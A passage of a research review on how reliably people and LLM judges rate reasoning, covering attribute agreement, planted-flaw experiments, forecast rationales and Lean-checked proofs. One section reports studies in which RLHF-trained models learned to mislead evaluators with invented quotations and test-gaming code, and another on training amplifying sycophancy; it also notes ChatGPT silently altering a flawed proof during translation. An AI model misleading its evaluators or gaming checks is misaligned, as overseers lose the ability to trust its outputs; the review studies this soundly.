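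High agreement on attributes also depends on counting only steady verdicts. When two judges chose different winners, both gave a steady verdict on an attribute only 22 percent of the time. When Cao and colleagues counted only the first reading, agreement fell from 85.9 to 69.5 percent. On pairs of responses with verdicts on both attributes and the winner, judges then agreed on attributes no more often than on the winner (76.5 versus 76.7 percent). The judges had stated their overall preference only once, so unsteady preferences could not be excluded in the same way. A fairer summary is that LLM judges agree on attributes when both have a steady opinion, but often at least one of them doesn't.

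### Whether people agree less on attributes that need checking

The seven people's answers barely test whether raters score separate qualities or one overall impression. They answered 55 attribute questions, and their answers to all 13 about concision, specificity or directness were unanimous. Only one question was about final-answer correctness, and none were about factual accuracy, logical validity or strategy quality.

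The correctness question came from a pair of responses that Cao and colleagues had included as a control. The task was to make 1,000 by adding eight 8s, but one response used multiplication and subtraction. Six people picked the other response as more correct and one abstained, but they didn't need to check any arithmetic to see that the first response had broken the rules.

People disagreed most on attributes that call for interpretation. They split three to three, with one abstention, on which of two lists of hobbies was funnier, and four to two on which advice about becoming a morning person was more insightful. They split six to one on a second question about insight. This is too little data to draw conclusions from, but it is consistent with the grading of research-level proofs, where mathematicians' agreement on insight was also among the lowest.

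Those mathematicians' ratings are better evidence of how checking affects agreement. They agreed far more often on the end result than on whether the logic was sound, though both need checking. A rater who already knows the end result can check it easily. Agreement probably depends more on how hard the check is for the particular rater than on whether a check is needed.

*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) also found differences between attributes in how well four LLM judges matched three clinical experts. Reliability was strong for guidance and informativeness, less certain for empathy, and partly inadequate for safety and relevance. Safety takes expertise to judge, but relevance is usually easy to see, so the split between visible and hidden attributes doesn't fully explain these results. The researchers averaged scores over 1,000 conversations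 before comparing them, so their figures measure whether judges and experts rank the sources of the replies alike, which is easier than agreeing on a single reply.

### How judges weigh the attributes

Judges that agree on the attributes can still choose different winners if they care about different things. Cao and colleagues estimated each judge's priorities with this model:

probability of choosing A = σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

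Each d is +1 if response A has more of an attribute, −1 if B does, and 0 if the judge gave no consistent verdict. The weight w is how much that attribute counts for the judge, b is any leaning toward A or B, and σ turns the total into a probability.

Cao and colleagues estimated how much weight each judge gave to different qualities. A judge's weights were nearly the same when estimated from different halves of the data, but they differed between judges, with an average correlation of 0.61. Gemma 4 31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, while Gemma 3 27B put empathy above correctness.

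Developers can collect a judge's verdict on each attribute and set the weights themselves instead of using the judge's own weighting. When Cao and colleagues fitted the weights to each dataset's preferred responses, the judges' average agreement with those preferences on new pairs rose from 66.5 to 72.0 percent, with no further training of the judges.

When two judges shared at least 20 steady attribute verdicts on a pair and agreed on all of them, they still chose different winners 14.5 percent of the time. Some of these disagreements must come from judges weighting the attributes differently, but some may come from qualities missing from the list or from noise.

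Another result counts against the idea that judges see much the same things. The model predicted a judge's choices correctly 82.2 percent of the time. Its accuracy fell to 79.9 percent with another judge's weights and to 73.9 percent with another judge's attribute verdicts. Differences in perception clearly matter, but Cao and colleagues warn that the two swaps aren't comparable in size, so the result doesn't prove that they matter more than differences in weighting.

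### Changing the style of an answer

Correlations don't show whether one attribute influences the score for another. An experiment can determine this by changing one feature and holding the rest fixed.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) asked LLMs to assess business models and added one sentence to the prompt saying that Peter Thiel, Elon Musk or an unknown person backed the business. A famous backer shifted the ratings by 12 to 13 percentage points. The paper calls this a halo effect, although a successful investor's support might be evidence that a business is sound. The shift is a mistake only if the rater's job was to assess the business model as described.

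A confident tone is more relevant to ratings of reasoning, since a model can sound confident even when it is wrong. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking and colleagues (2023) instructed language models to answer more or less assertively, or in more or less complex language. Crowdworkers and experts then checked the answers for errors. The crowdworkers underestimated how many answers contained factual errors or inconsistencies, and they were less likely to notice these in assertive answers.

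The experts found fewer factual errors in the more complex answers, but the crowdworkers' error counts didn't vary with complexity.

Assertiveness had no significant effect on how often crowdworkers reported contradictions, irrelevance or bad formatting. It seems to have mainly affected judgments of accuracy, perhaps because people take confidence as a sign that the writer knows the facts. If a confident tone had simply improved the overall impression, crowdworkers would probably have reported fewer of the other problems too.

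However, the instructions changed more than the tone. When Hosking and colleagues asked for less assertive answers, the rate of wrongful refusals rose from 3.5 to 24 percent. People also tended to rate simple answers as less assertive, so the two attributes were hard to separate. The answers came from 2023 models, whose errors may have been easier or harder to spot than those of current models.

More recent studies of preferences support the same conclusion, but less directly. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (Li, Ganti and colleagues, 2025) scored models' explanations on 12 attributes and tested which scores best predicted the explanation people preferred. Correctness, completeness and plausibility were among the best predictors. The paper defines plausibility as sounding right "regardless of truth", so people may be rewarding explanations for sounding right.

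That reading has weak points. On data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, plausibility was among the top five predictors whether the human scorers or any of three LLM judges rated the attributes. On a smaller set of 80 questions, it made the top five with only one of these four sources of ratings. The same scorers also rated both plausibility and correctness, and a scorer who thinks an explanation is correct will naturally find it plausible. The human scorers were three of the researchers, and they didn't measure how well they agreed with each other.

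The *JudgeProfile* data contain a similar hint. For a typical judge, the response it found more assertive was also the one marked as preferred in the dataset 64.9 percent of the time. But the response with more hedging was preferred 54.3 percent of the time, so confidence can't fully explain the preferences. Longer responses have room for more assertive language and more hedging, and length itself also affects ratings.

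A cleaner experiment would keep the argument word for word and change only how sure it sounds. For example, the chatbot's answer about n² + n could end with an admission that it has no proof. A rater who separates the attributes should then give it a higher score for honesty and the same score for rigor. A rater who lowers the rigor score probably mistook the original's confidence for proof.

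## Experiments with planted flaws

Researchers can put a known flaw into a sound proof, though they can't add a measured amount of rigor to one. They then mix flawed copies with untouched ones and ask raters which are which. The rates of hits and false alarms give a d-prime, as they did for the panelists who had to spot extra bittering agent in beer.

### Planting a flaw in a short proof

Take this proof that if n² is divisible by 3, then so is n:

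> Suppose n is not divisible by 3. Then n is 3k + 1 or 3k + 2 for some whole number k. If n = 3k + 1, then n² = 3(3k² + 2k) + 1, which is not divisible by 3. If n = 3k + 2, then n² = 3(3k² + 4k + 1) + 1, which is not divisible by 3 either. So n² is divisible by 3 only if n is.

| Flaw | Edit | What goes wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing case | Delete everything about 3k + 2 | The proof no longer covers numbers such as 5 and 8 |
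| Circular step | Replace the second calculation with "then n² is not divisible by 3, because n is not" | The step assumes what the proof is supposed to show |
| Overstated conclusion | Add "The same is true of every whole number in place of 3" | It fails for 4, which divides 2² but not 2 |

The first two edits make the proof less rigorous but leave its conclusion true, so a rater can't catch them by checking the conclusion. The third leaves the original proof intact and adds a claim that the proof doesn't support, which should mainly lower the score for honesty.

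An edit can leave clues that reveal a planted flaw. If a researcher deletes the 3k + 1 case but forgets to delete the word "either" at the end of the other case, a rater can see that something is missing without checking any algebra. The circular step stands out because it uses words where the other case uses a formula, and the overstated version is one sentence longer than the rest.

The remedy is to edit the sound copies too. One could end with the correct statement "The same is true of 5 in place of 3". Another could include "then n² is not divisible by 3, because 2² is not", a valid shortcut that differs from the circular step by a single symbol.

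It also helps to ask raters where the flaw is. Weber (2008) describes a study in which 13 mathematics students assessed a flawed proof. Six rejected it, but only two for a legitimate mathematical reason, so counting rejections alone would have credited all six with finding the flaw.

### Mathematicians judging short proofs

In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock (2012) gave six short proofs to 12 research mathematicians and 18 first-year undergraduates. Three of the proofs contain clear mistakes, though the researchers didn't plant these themselves. One is meant to show that there are infinitely many primes of the form 4k + 1, but it relies on the false claim that any number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that does the same. The number 21 is a counterexample, because its prime factors, 3 and 7, both leave a remainder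 of 3.

All 12 mathematicians rejected all three flawed proofs. The undergraduates accepted the flawed proofs 28 times out of 54 and the other three proofs 26 times out of 54, so as a group they showed no sign of telling the two kinds apart.

The mathematicians disagreed about the other three proofs, accepting one by 7 to 5, rejecting another by 7 to 5, and splitting 6 to 6 on the third. The rejected proof, of the claim about n² and 3, goes straight from "n × n is a multiple of 3" to "n is a multiple of 3". That step is fine if the reader may use the fact that a prime that divides a product must divide one of its factors. But the claim is a special case of that fact, so a strict reader could object that the proof skips the only thing that needed proving. If a researcher had planted this gap, the five mathematicians who accepted the proof would have counted as missing a flaw, even though they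 may have seen the gap and considered it harmless.

A larger study suggests that such disagreements aren't mainly oversights. In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 mathematicians to judge one calculus proof and again found substantial disagreement. Applied mathematicians accepted it more often than pure mathematicians did. The researchers then showed those who had accepted the proof an objection other mathematicians had raised, and most kept their verdict. People don't like to reverse a decision they have just made, but a mathematician who had simply overlooked a fatal error would probably have changed their verdict.

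Mathematicians agree much more about ordinary arguments. For *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, Weber and Czocher (2019) showed five arguments to 94 mathematicians. According to Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021), 62 percent accepted a computer-assisted proof and 39 percent a visual one, but agreement on each of the other three was above 98 percent. One of those three relied only on empirical evidence, like the chatbot's four checks of n² + n, and every mathematician rejected it. A planted flaw therefore has a dependable right answer if it breaks a standard kind of step, but not if it only leaves out some detail.

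Who raters think wrote a text can also affect how they judge it. In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians evaluations of proof*, Davies told nine mathematicians that a colleague had written an argument, and later told them that an undergraduate had. They judged the same text differently, which is a good reason not to tell raters who or what wrote an output.

Inglis and Alcock also recorded eye movements. The undergraduates spent 55 percent of their reading time on formulas, compared with 45 percent for the mathematicians. The mathematicians looked back and forth between neighboring lines more often, presumably to check whether one followed from the other. A reader who studies each formula on its own can easily miss a flaw in the link between two of them.

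### Students and clinicians checking AI outputs

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had 125 undergraduates check AI-written solutions to grade-school word problems. Each student saw ten solutions, nine of which had a planted error, such as a wrong calculation, a missing step or a bad unit conversion. Students who read plain text gave the right verdict 73.5 percent of the time and named the right step 66.1 percent of the time. For students who instead saw the steps as a diagram, with lines linking each quantity to the results that depend on it, the figures were 85.6 and 85.2 percent.

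The verdicts are hard to interpret, because a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90 percent and beaten all the groups. The results for naming the step are more convincing, since students couldn't get those right by flagging everything. The paper also reports an identical test statistic (13.12) for verdicts, steps and response times, so at least two of the three are probably copying errors. Its separate comparisons between formats still favor the diagram. College students reading ordinary text still missed many errors in grade-school arithmetic.

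In some experiments with clinicians, researchers planted a wrong answer instead of a flawed argument. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes one such experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 percent.

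Part of this gap could come from right suggestions raising accuracy, not only from wrong ones lowering it. But another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong advice lowered accuracy well below the baseline. It also reports that adding explanations to an AI system's advice doesn't reliably prevent this and sometimes increases trust in wrong advice. The radiologists often followed the suggestion even with the mammogram in front of them, so a rater who reads a model's confident conclusion first may well judge the argument for it leniently.

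### Why errors can get harder to see after training

Training on human ratings tends to remove the errors that raters notice. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, 50 obvious and 50 subtle, and raters catch 90 percent of the obvious ones and 20 percent of the subtle ones. If training removes every error they catch, 5 obvious errors and 40 subtle ones remain. The model now makes fewer errors, but raters would catch only 28 percent of them, compared with 55 percent of the original errors.

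Training can also reward whatever makes an answer look right. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyzes one example. If people prefer answers that agree with them, the reward model learns to score agreement highly, and training the language model against it can make the language model agree more often, even with false statements. Errors may then become more convincing without becoming less common.

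In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens with real evaluators. They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Thirty-five people with reading or teaching experience had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program. The models made the errors themselves, but the researchers knew from answer keys and test suites which outputs were wrong.

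| Task | What the training rewarded | Wrong outputs approved before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Story questions | Predicted ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy. The table counts only questions that a model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase isn't due to the trained model getting only the harder questions wrong. In the first row's setup, evaluators misjudged 58.5 percent of all the trained model's answers, which is worse than random guessing.

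The original question-answering model's arguments sometimes supported one answer at the start and the other at the end, which evaluators easily noticed. The trained model's arguments were consistent and supported wrong answers with convincing invented quotations. In one programming example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8 percent of the full test suite. The original model's program passed 58.3 percent, but its clearer structure made its error easier to find.

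Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) dispute that this was normal training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that the code cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 percent of the examples didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models were never given the story. A model trained this way can still learn to write convincing answers, though it has little chance to learn which answers are correct.

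Chandna and colleagues repeated the training from the table's second row with a newer model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, and the reward no longer increased at the expense of accuracy. They attribute the original trade-off entirely to the missing text, but their results don't quite support this. When they kept the newer model and cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the trade-off didn't return. The change of model or one of their smaller fixes must also have mattered.

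Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluations, so the finding that people approved more of the wrong answers after this particular training still stands. It is unclear how often ordinary training has this effect. They don't dispute the general risk, and they point out that optimizing for users' feedback has already led to misleading behavior in deployed systems.

### LLM judges and broken reasoning

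In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) planted flaws in 450 solutions to competition mathematics problems. The solutions had a median length of 13 steps, and people had already marked every step as correct. A language model rewrote one step near the middle of each solution so that it no longer followed from the one before, for example by changing "add 19x" to "subtract 19x". Three LLM judges then did two tasks. In the first, they read the solution up to the altered step and said whether that step followed. In the second, they read the whole solution and said which step was wrong, if any. They also did both tasks with the original solutions.

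| | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged the altered step | 82.7% | 94.7% | 92.0% |
| Flagged the original step | 11.4% | 29.6% | 10.4% |
| Flagged a solution with an altered step | 89.3% | 88.4% | 94.2% |
| Flagged an original solution | 54.9% | 49.3% | 40.4% |
| Named the exact altered step | 57.6% | 55.8% | 68.0% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 flagged the most altered steps in the first task but was the worst at locating them in the second, where o4-mini did best. Mittal and Arike conclude that the ranking of judges depends on the task. But DeepSeek-V3.1 also flagged nearly three in ten sound steps, and its 2.7-point lead over o4-mini in the first task isn't statistically significant.

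After correction for false alarms, o4-mini ranks first in both tasks. In the first task, its d-prime is about 2.7, while GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 both score about 2.15. DeepSeek-V3.1 therefore caught more flaws than GPT-4.1 only because it had a lower threshold for flagging them.

False alarms were much more common with whole solutions, perhaps because each step gives the judges another chance to object. Some false alarms may be real gaps that the people who marked the original solutions accepted. The judges also tended to name a step earlier than the altered one, so they may have stopped at the first step that looked suspicious.

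In the first task, o4-mini caught 93 percent of the edits that only changed a number, compared with 81 percent of the 37 edits that reworded a step more heavily. It also did better on steps with more mathematical symbols, so arguments in plain prose may be harder to judge than these results suggest. All three judges are 2025 models, and current models may do better.

Judges had more trouble with missing steps. Mittal and Arike deleted between 10 and 70 percent of the steps in the middle part of each solution and asked the judges to score its completeness from 0 to 4. At 70 percent, a typical 13-step solution loses six steps, but the judges' average scores were still between 2.9 and 3.3. Reference scores from GPT-4.1, which was given the deleted steps, averaged 2.2. They aren't an independent standard, but they show that the same model is much stricter when it is given the missing steps.

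People seem to have a similar problem. The review *For the record* reports that omissions in AI-drafted clinical notes may be especially hard for clinicians to spot, because they have to notice that something is missing. A rater could likewise miss the deleted case in the proof about n² and 3, because every remaining sentence is true except the one that introduces the cases.

### Are planted flaws too easy?

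A researcher can only plant flaws that someone, or some model, has thought of. Planted flaws may also leave traces that real ones don't. If an edit changes "5! = 120" to "4! = 24" and the next step still uses 120, a judge that reads the whole solution can spot the mismatch. A model that had really made the mistake would probably have used 24 in the next step. Mittal and Arike acknowledge that surface cues may reveal some of their edits.

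Raters in these experiments also know they are looking for flaws. Inglis and Alcock point out that their participants read each proof to decide whether it was valid, and that people may read differently when they want to understand a proof. Someone who scores an answer for general quality is probably less suspicious than a rater looking for flaws or a participant checking a proof.

There is some evidence that success with deliberate flaws doesn't carry over to natural ones. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that looks for signs of misbehavior in a model's internal activity. In earlier research, a similar detector had almost perfectly separated flawed programs from sound ones in a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs. On the flawed programs from Wen and colleagues' own training, the detector did little better than chance. The drop shows how misleading a test on deliberate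 flaws can be, although the detector isn't a rater reading an argument. Similarly, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* warns that finding errors deliberately inserted into radiology reports isn't evidence of fewer errors in live reporting.

Researchers can make planted flaws less crude by screening them, but the flaws that pass are still ones that a language model wrote on request. Han and colleagues started with 8,499 pieces of flawed reasoning and discarded 1,313, mainly by having a language model apply the same criteria as their student reviewers.

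When flaws occur naturally, often nobody knows the right answer. If 12 mathematicians split evenly over a proof, a researcher can't tell which six are wrong. Wen and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing tasks with checkable results, but checking the result doesn't show whether the reasoning was sound or where it failed. If a model picks the right answer to a question about a story and supports it with an invented quotation, an evaluator who approves the answer counts as correct.

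Planted flaws are therefore more informative when raters miss them. If judges give about 3 out of 4 for completeness to a solution with six of its 13 steps removed, they are unlikely to notice a subtler omission. Catching 92 percent of altered steps is weaker evidence of how many of a model's own errors a judge would catch, especially if earlier training has already removed the obvious ones.

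## Ratings compared with outcomes and hidden facts

Experiments with planted flaws show whether raters can find defects that a researcher thought of. To test ratings of ordinary reasoning, researchers can compare them with a fact the rater couldn't see, such as whether a forecast came true or whether a model ran the test it mentions. The researcher establishes this fact without relying on anyone's opinion of the text. If raters who read only the text give scores that correlate with the facts, they must have picked up something in the text that also correlates with those facts. Unlike agreement between raters, this tests validity directly.

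This test is reliable only to the extent that the fact is linked to the attribute being rated. The chatbot was right that n² + n is always even, so anyone who checked its rigor score against the outcome would have concluded that its argument was good.

### Rating the reasoning behind forecasts

Between 2011 and 2015, IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, sponsored a tournament in which people estimated the probability of political and economic events and could explain their estimates in writing. One forecaster gave a 2 percent chance that talks with North Korea would resume before 2014, because time was running out and Kim Jong Un had shown no willingness to discuss nuclear weapons. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared such rationales with what happened.

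In the tournament's last season, other forecasters rated selected rationales for usefulness from 1 to 5. Usefulness meant how well a rationale applied the tournament's checklist of good practice, which included comparing the case with similar past ones and considering unlikely events. The raters had made forecasts on the same questions, so they knew the subject, but they didn't see the probability that went with each rationale. Karvetski and colleagues analyzed 5,190 rationales with at least three ratings each.

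They also had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, score every rationale from 0 to 2 on sixty reasoning patterns, such as statistical reasoning, confirmation bias and extreme confidence. They then combined these scores into one, using a regression fitted to forecasters' accuracy in the first three seasons.

The measure of accuracy for a yes-or-no question is the Brier score:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

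A Brier score measures how far a forecast's probability was from the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. To allow for hard questions, the researchers compared each forecast's Brier score with that of the median of up to 11 earlier forecasts. For each forecaster, they averaged a similar measure over at least ten questions.

| Correlation with the accuracy of | Human ratings | Sixty patterns |
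| --- | --- | --- |
| Single forecasts (5,190) | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| Forecasters (141) | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The difference in the first row is far too large to be due to chance, but the one in the second row isn't statistically significant (p = 0.097). That second difference becomes significant when the analysis includes forecasters with as few as five rated rationales (0.36 versus 0.48, p = 0.028).

The comparison favors the model in two ways. GPT-4o saw the forecast as well as the rationale, and the pattern with the largest positive weight for both kinds of accuracy was whether the two matched, which the human raters couldn't judge. The weights were also fitted to earlier outcomes, whereas the human score was a single, unfitted impression. The result shows that the material contained information about accuracy that the raters' scores missed, but not that GPT-4o would have beaten people if both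 had given one overall score for quality.

The raters agreed weakly, with an average kappa of 0.24 and a correlation of 0.33 between two raters. This disagreement can explain very little of the low correlation of 0.07, because each rationale had about 11 ratings on average. By the formula for averaging over raters, the mean of 11 such ratings has a reliability of about 0.85. The raters shared a preference for longer rationales. The square root of a rationale's word count correlated at 0.62 with its average rating and at −0.03 with the accuracy of the forecast.

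Patterns that went with accuracy also tended to go with higher ratings (a correlation of 0.45 across the patterns), but raters gave them the wrong weights. When the researchers predicted ratings from all the patterns and length together, length had the largest weight, whereas its weight for predicting accuracy was small and negative. Extreme confidence, such as stating flatly that something will happen, had the largest weight for predicting accuracy, a negative one, but raters almost ignored it. The crowdworkers who overlooked more errors in assertive answers had a similar weakness.

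GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed more closely than the people did, with a kappa of 0.59 on the sixty patterns. Part of this higher agreement probably comes from the questions, because each pattern is a narrow question with its own definition. The scores also depended on how the researchers asked for them. When GPT-4o scored each pattern in a separate call, only 59.6 percent of its scores stayed the same.

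Both methods were better at spotting weak forecasts than at ranking good ones. The researchers sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by human rating. Accuracy improved from the lowest group to the third, but did not differ significantly among the middle three groups or among the top three. Raters like these could help discard the worst arguments, but their scores would be a poor guide to which of two decent arguments is better.

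### Why a single outcome is a noisy test

Suppose an event has a 70 percent chance of happening. A careful forecaster puts it at 70 percent and an overconfident one at 90 percent. If the event happens, the overconfident forecaster gets the better Brier score, 0.01 versus 0.09. If it doesn't, the careful forecaster gets the better score, 0.49 versus 0.81. The overconfident forecaster therefore scores better 70 percent of the time, even though the careful one has the better average score (0.21 versus 0.25). Over ten such questions, the careful forecaster scores better 62 percent of the time and worse 15 percent of the time, and the two tie in the rest.

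Even a perfect rater's scores for reasoning would therefore correlate only weakly with single outcomes. In another part of the study, forecasters' accuracy in the previous season correlated at 0.70 with their accuracy over the next season, but at only 0.13 with the accuracy of their single forecasts. The samples differ, but compared with 0.13, a correlation of 0.07 looks less like complete failure.

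Averaging over many questions removes most of the luck but changes what the test measures. Someone who writes careful rationales may also follow the news and update their forecasts often, which the season-long measure rewards. The correlation of 0.40 may partly reflect this diligence rather than the quality of the arguments that the raters read. Rationale length fits this explanation, because across the whole tournament it had almost no correlation with the accuracy of single forecasts but correlated at 0.24 with forecasters' overall accuracy. A preference for long rationales can therefore help raters identify good forecasters without helping them identify good arguments.

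Karvetski and colleagues then applied the same sixty patterns and weights to a second dataset of 42,809 rationales from a newer forecasting experiment. Its questions resolved in summer 2025, after GPT-4o's training data ended, so the model couldn't have remembered the outcomes. People did slightly better than the model on single forecasts (a correlation of 0.19 against 0.16), but the model still did better on forecasters (0.46 against 0.33).

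It isn't clear why people did so much better on single forecasts than in the tournament. With the single forecasts, they rated how helpful a rationale was for updating their own forecast, which may be a better question than how well it followed a checklist. But the questions being forecast, the forecasters and the form of the forecasts were different too. Raters again favored longer rationales, and length correlated with these ratings at 0.53, more than any of the sixty patterns did.

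People wrote the rationales in both datasets. A person who writes 200 words full of facts has probably spent some time on the question, but a language model can write as much about a question it has no useful information on. Length and factual detail may therefore be even weaker evidence of accuracy in AI outputs, and raters who reward them may do worse.

### Rerunning a model from each step

A forecast's outcome tests a whole argument. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) instead tried to determine a hidden fact about each step of a reasoning trace, namely how much the step changed the answer the model was likely to give.

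To measure this, they stopped a trace at one step and had the model continue from there 50 times. The share of these reruns that reached the original final answer is the value at that point. A step's contribution is the change it makes:

contribution of a step = value just after the step − value just before it

If 26 of 50 reruns from just before a step reach the original answer, and 47 of 50 from just after it do, the step contributed 0.42. If all 50 reach it from both points, the step contributed zero, whatever it contains.

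In one trace on a competition geometry problem, the model checked its work twice. The first check, for an error in setting up the problem, had no effect on the probability of its final answer. The second, for wrong coordinates for one point, uncovered a sign error and raised that probability from about 52 to 94 percent. The sentences that open the two checks are so alike that a reader couldn't tell from them which check mattered.

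Du and colleagues generated 1,800 solutions to mathematics problems with each of three small Qwen models. They counted a step as consequential if it very probably changed the value by more than 0.1. To check for noise in the reruns, they split the reruns in half and repeated the analysis. Between 97 and 99 percent of the steps selected from one half also passed in the other. Only about 2 percent of the steps in the traces they used to test judges were consequential.

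Four LLM judges then rated each step's contribution from the text. The researchers scored the judges on how well their ratings ranked the consequential steps at the top. A perfect score is 1, and a random order scores about 0.02. Noise in the measured contributions would keep even a perfect judge below 1, so the researchers estimated the best achievable score, or noise ceiling, by using half of the reruns to predict the results of the other half. The best judge reached one-ninth of this ceiling on problems from five test sets and one-sixth on problems from another set.

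Training helped mainly on traces that ended in a wrong answer. The researchers trained models on measured contributions and tested them on new problems from the same five sets. The trained models scored 0.28 to 0.30 on wrong-answer traces, about half the ceiling, but only 0.065 to 0.10 on right-answer traces, where the ceiling was more than 0.5. The higher scores may partly reflect a shortcut, because in wrong solutions the consequential step is often the one that states the final answer, and that step is easy to guess.

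This is strong evidence that LLM judges can't tell from the text which steps moved the model toward its answer, but much weaker evidence about whether they can judge rigor. For example, a proof that n² + n is always even depends on the observation that one of two neighboring whole numbers must be even. But if the model would make that observation on nearly every rerun, the step contributes almost nothing by this measure. A judge who correctly called it essential to the proof would still be wrong about its effect on the model's answer.

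The study also had no human raters. Its judges were models with up to 32 billion parameters, and the solutions in the main test came from a 1.7-billion-parameter model with extended thinking turned off. Results were also weak for a somewhat larger model's solutions, but neither people nor the strongest current models have served as judges in this test.

### Machine-checked proofs as a standard for rigor

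Mathematics has a more direct standard. Lean is a proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof written in its formal language only if every step follows, regardless of how famous the author is or how well the proof reads. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written with Anthropic's model Claude, as more than 17 million lines of Lean. According to *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026), a public process certified it within a day, before anyone had written out the full argument for human readers.

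A rater can reach the right verdict without judging rigor. Fukui, a psychiatrist, had submitted a long paper claiming that no three-by-three magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A reviewer rejected it without looking for an error, because claimed proofs of this problem almost always contain one. The reviewer suggested translating the argument into Lean, and while doing this Fukui found a claim that the paper had never proved. Translating a proof into Lean can also expose gaps in work that readers have accepted. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that its system caught one in a published proof this way.

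Lean can check a written proof only after it has been translated, and the translation can correct errors in the original. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a bad proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). It then relies on both factors being nonnegative, but x − 1 is negative whenever x is below 1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factoring without flagging the change, and Lean accepted the result. A researcher who used Lean's verdict as the answer key would have marked a rater wrong for rejecting the written proof.

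Lean proofs can also differ from written proofs in serious mathematics. In OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, one written estimate uses four extra derivatives where the closest Lean version needs five. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean version establishes the theorem but doesn't check every step of the paper. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong. To test a rating of rigor, a check has to match the step that the rater read. *FaithSieve* (2026) explains that if a written proof goes from a to b and then from b to c, a Lean proof that a implies c doesn't show that either step is sound.

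A failed check is also hard to interpret, because the error may be in the translation into Lean rather than in the mathematics. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) had Claude models write thousands of proofs in which each written step came with its own Lean step. Another Claude model then reread 99 of the proofs without knowing Lean's results. It disputed 1 of the 52 that had passed, but found no error in 20 of the 47 that had failed. The researchers later removed the kinds of failure that came from the Lean code, but the model had judged 13 of 30 rejected steps to be sound in the two largest categories they kept.

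*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) describes a similar pattern in research mathematics. While AI agents translated a theorem from quantum complexity theory into Lean, they and their reviewers recorded 25 suspected discrepancies with the original paper. Nine were not discrepancies, 13 led to repairs in the Lean version, and three led to corrections in formal theorem statements.

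A Lean pass is therefore good evidence that a written step is sound if someone has confirmed that the Lean version matches it, while a failure only means that the step needs another look. LLM judges do fairly well by this standard. Four commercial models were tested on 200 proofs from the *LeanPRM* collection, and each labeled every step correctly in 72 to 80 percent of the proofs. In one set of runs, all four got the same 26 proofs wrong, so they may share a weakness, or some of the reference labels may be wrong.

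Studies that include human verdicts have mostly used them to check the software. In *LeanSide* (2026), students in a linear algebra course submitted proofs to a system that translated them into Lean. Experts judged 56 of the 137 proofs fully correct, but the system reported an error in 11 of these and marked another four as incomplete. It also mistranslated 22 of the 117 steps that the experts considered wrong, often because it corrected a small mistake, such as a missing transpose, so that the code would run.

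Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Ramanujan Challenge Results*, had people judge 137 submissions to a number theory contest, most of them probably written with AI. Among submissions that came with Lean code containing no unproved placeholders, the reviewers judged 58 percent of the code correct but only 49 percent of the written proofs, so in at least 9 percent of cases they judged the code correct but not the whole written proof. Where the code contained placeholders, they judged only 11 percent of the written proofs correct. These figures don't test the human reviewers, because one person judged each part and the reviewers discussed their verdicts. Three LLM judges that read the submissions without extra help matched the human verdicts on written proofs 66 percent of the time (kappa 0.50).

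In a direct test of human ratings, people would judge written steps without seeing any Lean results, and researchers would compare their verdicts with Lean's results on faithful translations of the same steps. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) gives a small example of what such a test could reveal, though it covers translations of mathematical statements, not proofs. Lean proved that four rejected translations were logically equivalent to ones that human reviewers had accepted for the same statements. Logically equivalent statements can still make different claims, so the rejections were not necessarily mistakes, but they should be rechecked.

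### Why honesty can't be read off the page

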